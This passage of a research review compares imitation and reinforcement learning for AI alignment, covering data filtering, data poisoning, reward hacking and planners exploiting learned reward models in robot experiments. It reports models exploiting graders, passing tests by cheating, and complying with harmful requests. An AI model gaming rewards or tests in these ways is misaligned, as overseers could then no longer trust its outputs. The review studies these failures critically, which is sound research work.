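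Training only on text with a harmfulness score of 0 made the model comply with more harmful requests after the maths stage, 43.8% compared with 38.8% for unfiltered text. Adding the rewritten text lowered the rate to 33.6%, adding refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and adding moral lessons lowered it to 20.0%. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model with no exposure to harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. If so, a chatbot's training data need to cover bad requests as well as good answers, because it can't choose what people ask it. This differs from the robot tasks, where the robot could avoid situations that weren't in its data and removing bad ones helped.

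A later project, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), adds synthetic text to an ordinary pretraining mix. It reports that the added text complements later training and only marginally affects general capabilities.

### If 99% of the data are good

Dearnaley generalises from the two pretraining papers. If 99% of the training data show good behaviour, he expects a capable model trained by imitation to behave well about 99% of the time, at least inside the training distribution.

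Imitating a fixed dataset limits how far training can amplify a flaw in the data. Imitation minimises the average of −ln π(y) over the data, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the data's. Suppose 1% of the examples show bad behaviour, and count only the choice between good and bad. A model that behaves badly 1% of the time has an average loss of 0.056, while one that does so 10% of the time has a loss of 0.127. Training therefore makes a flaw less frequent if the model overproduces it, whereas training against a reward model that overrates the flaw would keep making it more frequent.

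A 1% failure rate may still be too high for an agent that takes many actions. Over 100 independent steps, the chance of at least one bad action is 63%. Dearnaley suggests combining several models that vote on or check each other's work, and thinks even 90% reliability would be enough to build on. As with ensembles of reward models, this helps only if the models make different mistakes.

An average over the data also doesn't show where the bad behaviour occurs. If the bad 1% all follows one kind of request, the best-fitting model answers that request badly every time, and anyone who wants bad behaviour can keep sending it. One commenter points to data poisoning, in which an attacker plants a few examples that affect a model's outputs far more than their share of the data would suggest. They add that a prompt asking a model to act as a capable assistant already takes it well away from most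 of its training text. Dearnaley answers that developers who want predictable behaviour should avoid prompts unlike the data. That seems hard to do with a public chatbot, because its users write the prompts.

Another commenter doubts that imitation escapes the problems of a flawed reward. Training on answers that graders would approve of could teach a model to agree with people and flatter them, much as RLHF does. Imitation still copies the graders' errors, though it avoids exaggerating them.

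The most serious objection, raised by commenters, is that some capabilities may require reinforcement learning, since nobody has a dataset of successful plans for a kind of business that doesn't exist yet. Dearnaley proposes turning the rater that such training would use into a classifier of good-enough behaviour, using it to label a large set of episodes like those the developer wants, and training on the labelled episodes. He claims that the resulting model would be equivalent to one trained by reinforcement learning, but more predictable.

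Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment partly supports Dearnaley, because imitating the outputs of a model trained online worked about as well as online training. But those outputs came from an online run. A developer who wanted a fixed dataset of solutions as good as those DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to write online would have needed another source for them. A dataset taken from an online run also contains any exploits the model learned during that run, unless the classifier catches them. Dearnaley accepts that reinforcement learning makes some things easier, and he isn't sure whether it is ever strictly necessary. His proposal therefore works better for teaching values to a model than for replacing all online training.

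### Exploits in the training examples

Conditional training labels the bad text in its data as bad. A dataset that presents bad behaviour as success is more dangerous. In the arithmetic puzzle that Khalifa and colleagues used, the cheating solutions had passed the tests, so nothing in the data distinguished them from legitimate ones.

The effects of bad examples may extend beyond the kind of task they show. *School of Reward Hacks* (2025) reports that models trained on fixed examples of exploiting graders also misbehaved in other ways. This counts against a simple reading of the 99% claim. A developer who measured only how often the finished model exploited graders would miss the other changes, and the share of bad examples in the data wouldn't predict them. A fixed dataset at least lets the developer search for such examples before training, which isn't possible with outputs a policy hasn't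 generated yet.

### Searching for high scores after training

A cautious policy trained on a sound dataset can still fail if a later search optimises its actions against a reward fitted to the data. Bakshi and Bose studied this in simulated robots. They trained a policy to imitate demonstrations, then fitted a reward model to comparisons of recorded behaviour. During use, a planner generated 256 plans of 20 actions each by adding noise to the imitating policy's actions. It took an average of the plans, weighted by exp(score/λ), carried out the first action and planned again. A lower λ gives more weight to the top-scoring plans, so the search optimises the score more strongly. In the main tests, the planner could predict the robot's movements exactly, so the search could not exploit errors in those predictions.

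The table gives the average true return in two tasks, opening a drawer and sliding a plate, with the number of successful runs in brackets. The synthetic labels came from a program that imitated a noisy grader.

| Method | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating policy alone | 898 (10 of 10) | 898 (10 of 10) | 1,111 (10 of 10) |
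| Gentle search | 707 (18 of 20) | 851 (20 of 20) | 950 (20 of 20) |
| Hard search | 504 (11 of 20) | 216 (0 of 20) | 436 (15 of 20) |
| Hard search, true reward | 1,090 (10 of 10) | 1,090 (10 of 10) | 1,139 (10 of 10) |

Hard search improved on imitation in both tasks when it used the true reward, but it harmed performance when it used the learned reward, most of all with the most accurate labels. One of the researchers supplied the human labels without knowing the true scores, and 97.6% of the definite choices were correct. The reward model fitted to these labels ranked 97% of unseen comparisons correctly, yet the robot pulled about 10 centimetres short of the handle.

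The problem seems to come from 55 pairs that the labeller couldn't tell apart. When Bakshi and Bose put all 300 pairs in their true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. It never did when they kept only the 245 decided pairs, also in their true order. A planner chooses among plans that differ only slightly, and comparisons that are easy for people reveal little about such differences. Labels can therefore be right on nearly everything in a dataset and still be a poor guide for search.

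On the drawer task, a reward model trained on 500 synthetic labels was 88% accurate on unseen comparisons, but its scores for the planner's own candidates had a correlation of only 0.07 with the truth. With 2,000 labels, hard search became safe on the drawer task but not on the plate task. On a window-opening task, search helped at every number of labels tested.

The safest remedy used 100 comparisons of the planner's candidates to estimate this correlation, and limited the chi-squared divergence accordingly. It kept 86% to 94% of the imitating policy's return on the drawer and plate, and it ruled out any search with the human-labelled reward. But a program with access to the true return made those comparisons. When the person who had labelled the training data made them instead, the robot opened the drawer in 5 of 10 runs, because the comparisons missed the same errors as the training labels.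 With a different person's comparisons, the robot opened the drawer in all 10 runs.

Using half of the 500 synthetic labels on the planner's own behaviour raised the return under hard search from 504 to 834, and to 975 with a cautious ensemble. Moving away from a fixed dataset was therefore the most helpful change. The experiments used small networks, two human labellers and usually ten runs per setting, but the gap between 10 successes in 10 and none in 20 is too large to be due to chance.

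### Cautious offline training before an online run

Developers often train a model offline and then continue online. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, claim that more caution offline makes exploitation worse online. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO at three values of λ, then trained each version online against the average score of three smaller reward models. The true goal was accuracy on school maths problems. Their damage measure rose from 31.1 at λ = 0.31 to 43.0 at λ = 1.00 and 145.8 at λ = 2.38.

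If true, this would be an important warning, but the evidence is weak. Three numbers can fall in six orders, so they would rise in sequence by chance one time in six, which can't support the reported p-value of less than 0.05. The results table also gives only one damage figure per setting, with no measure of variation between runs. The recommended "optimal" λ of 1.08 comes from fitting a curve with three adjustable numbers to three points. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that such a curve will always fit exactly.

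The damage measure has its own problems. It starts from a gap:

gap = (proxy reward / its starting size) − (true reward / its starting size).

Damage is the total area where the gap is positive, so it excludes negative values. The gap was mostly negative, reaching about −3 million at the lowest λ. A negative gap means that the proxy had risen less than true accuracy, relative to where each began. Sahoo and colleagues instead read the negative values as the proxy overestimating true performance, which contradicts their definition.

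Such numbers probably come from dividing by the starting reward. A Bradley–Terry reward has an arbitrary zero point, so its starting value can be tiny. A score that goes from 0.001 to 1 has risen a thousandfold, but if every score were ten points higher, the same change would be a rise of about 10%. The measure can therefore give different values for reward models that rank every output identically.

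The data also don't match the proposed mechanism, in which cautious DPO makes a policy's outputs less varied and so pushes them away from the reward models' training data. The three policies had almost the same entropy (a measure of variety) before the online stage, at 0.81 to 0.82, and the most cautious policy's outputs were the closest to the reward models' training data. The derivation in the mathematical appendix gives the opposite relationship, with entropy rising as λ rises. The online KL penalty depended on λ too, so the runs differed in both stages and the comparison can't isolate the effect of the offline stage.

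Khalifa and colleagues' puzzle experiment is better evidence that an offline stage can make a later online stage worse. But the harm came from cheating solutions in the fixed data, and the experiment didn't vary how cautious the offline training was.
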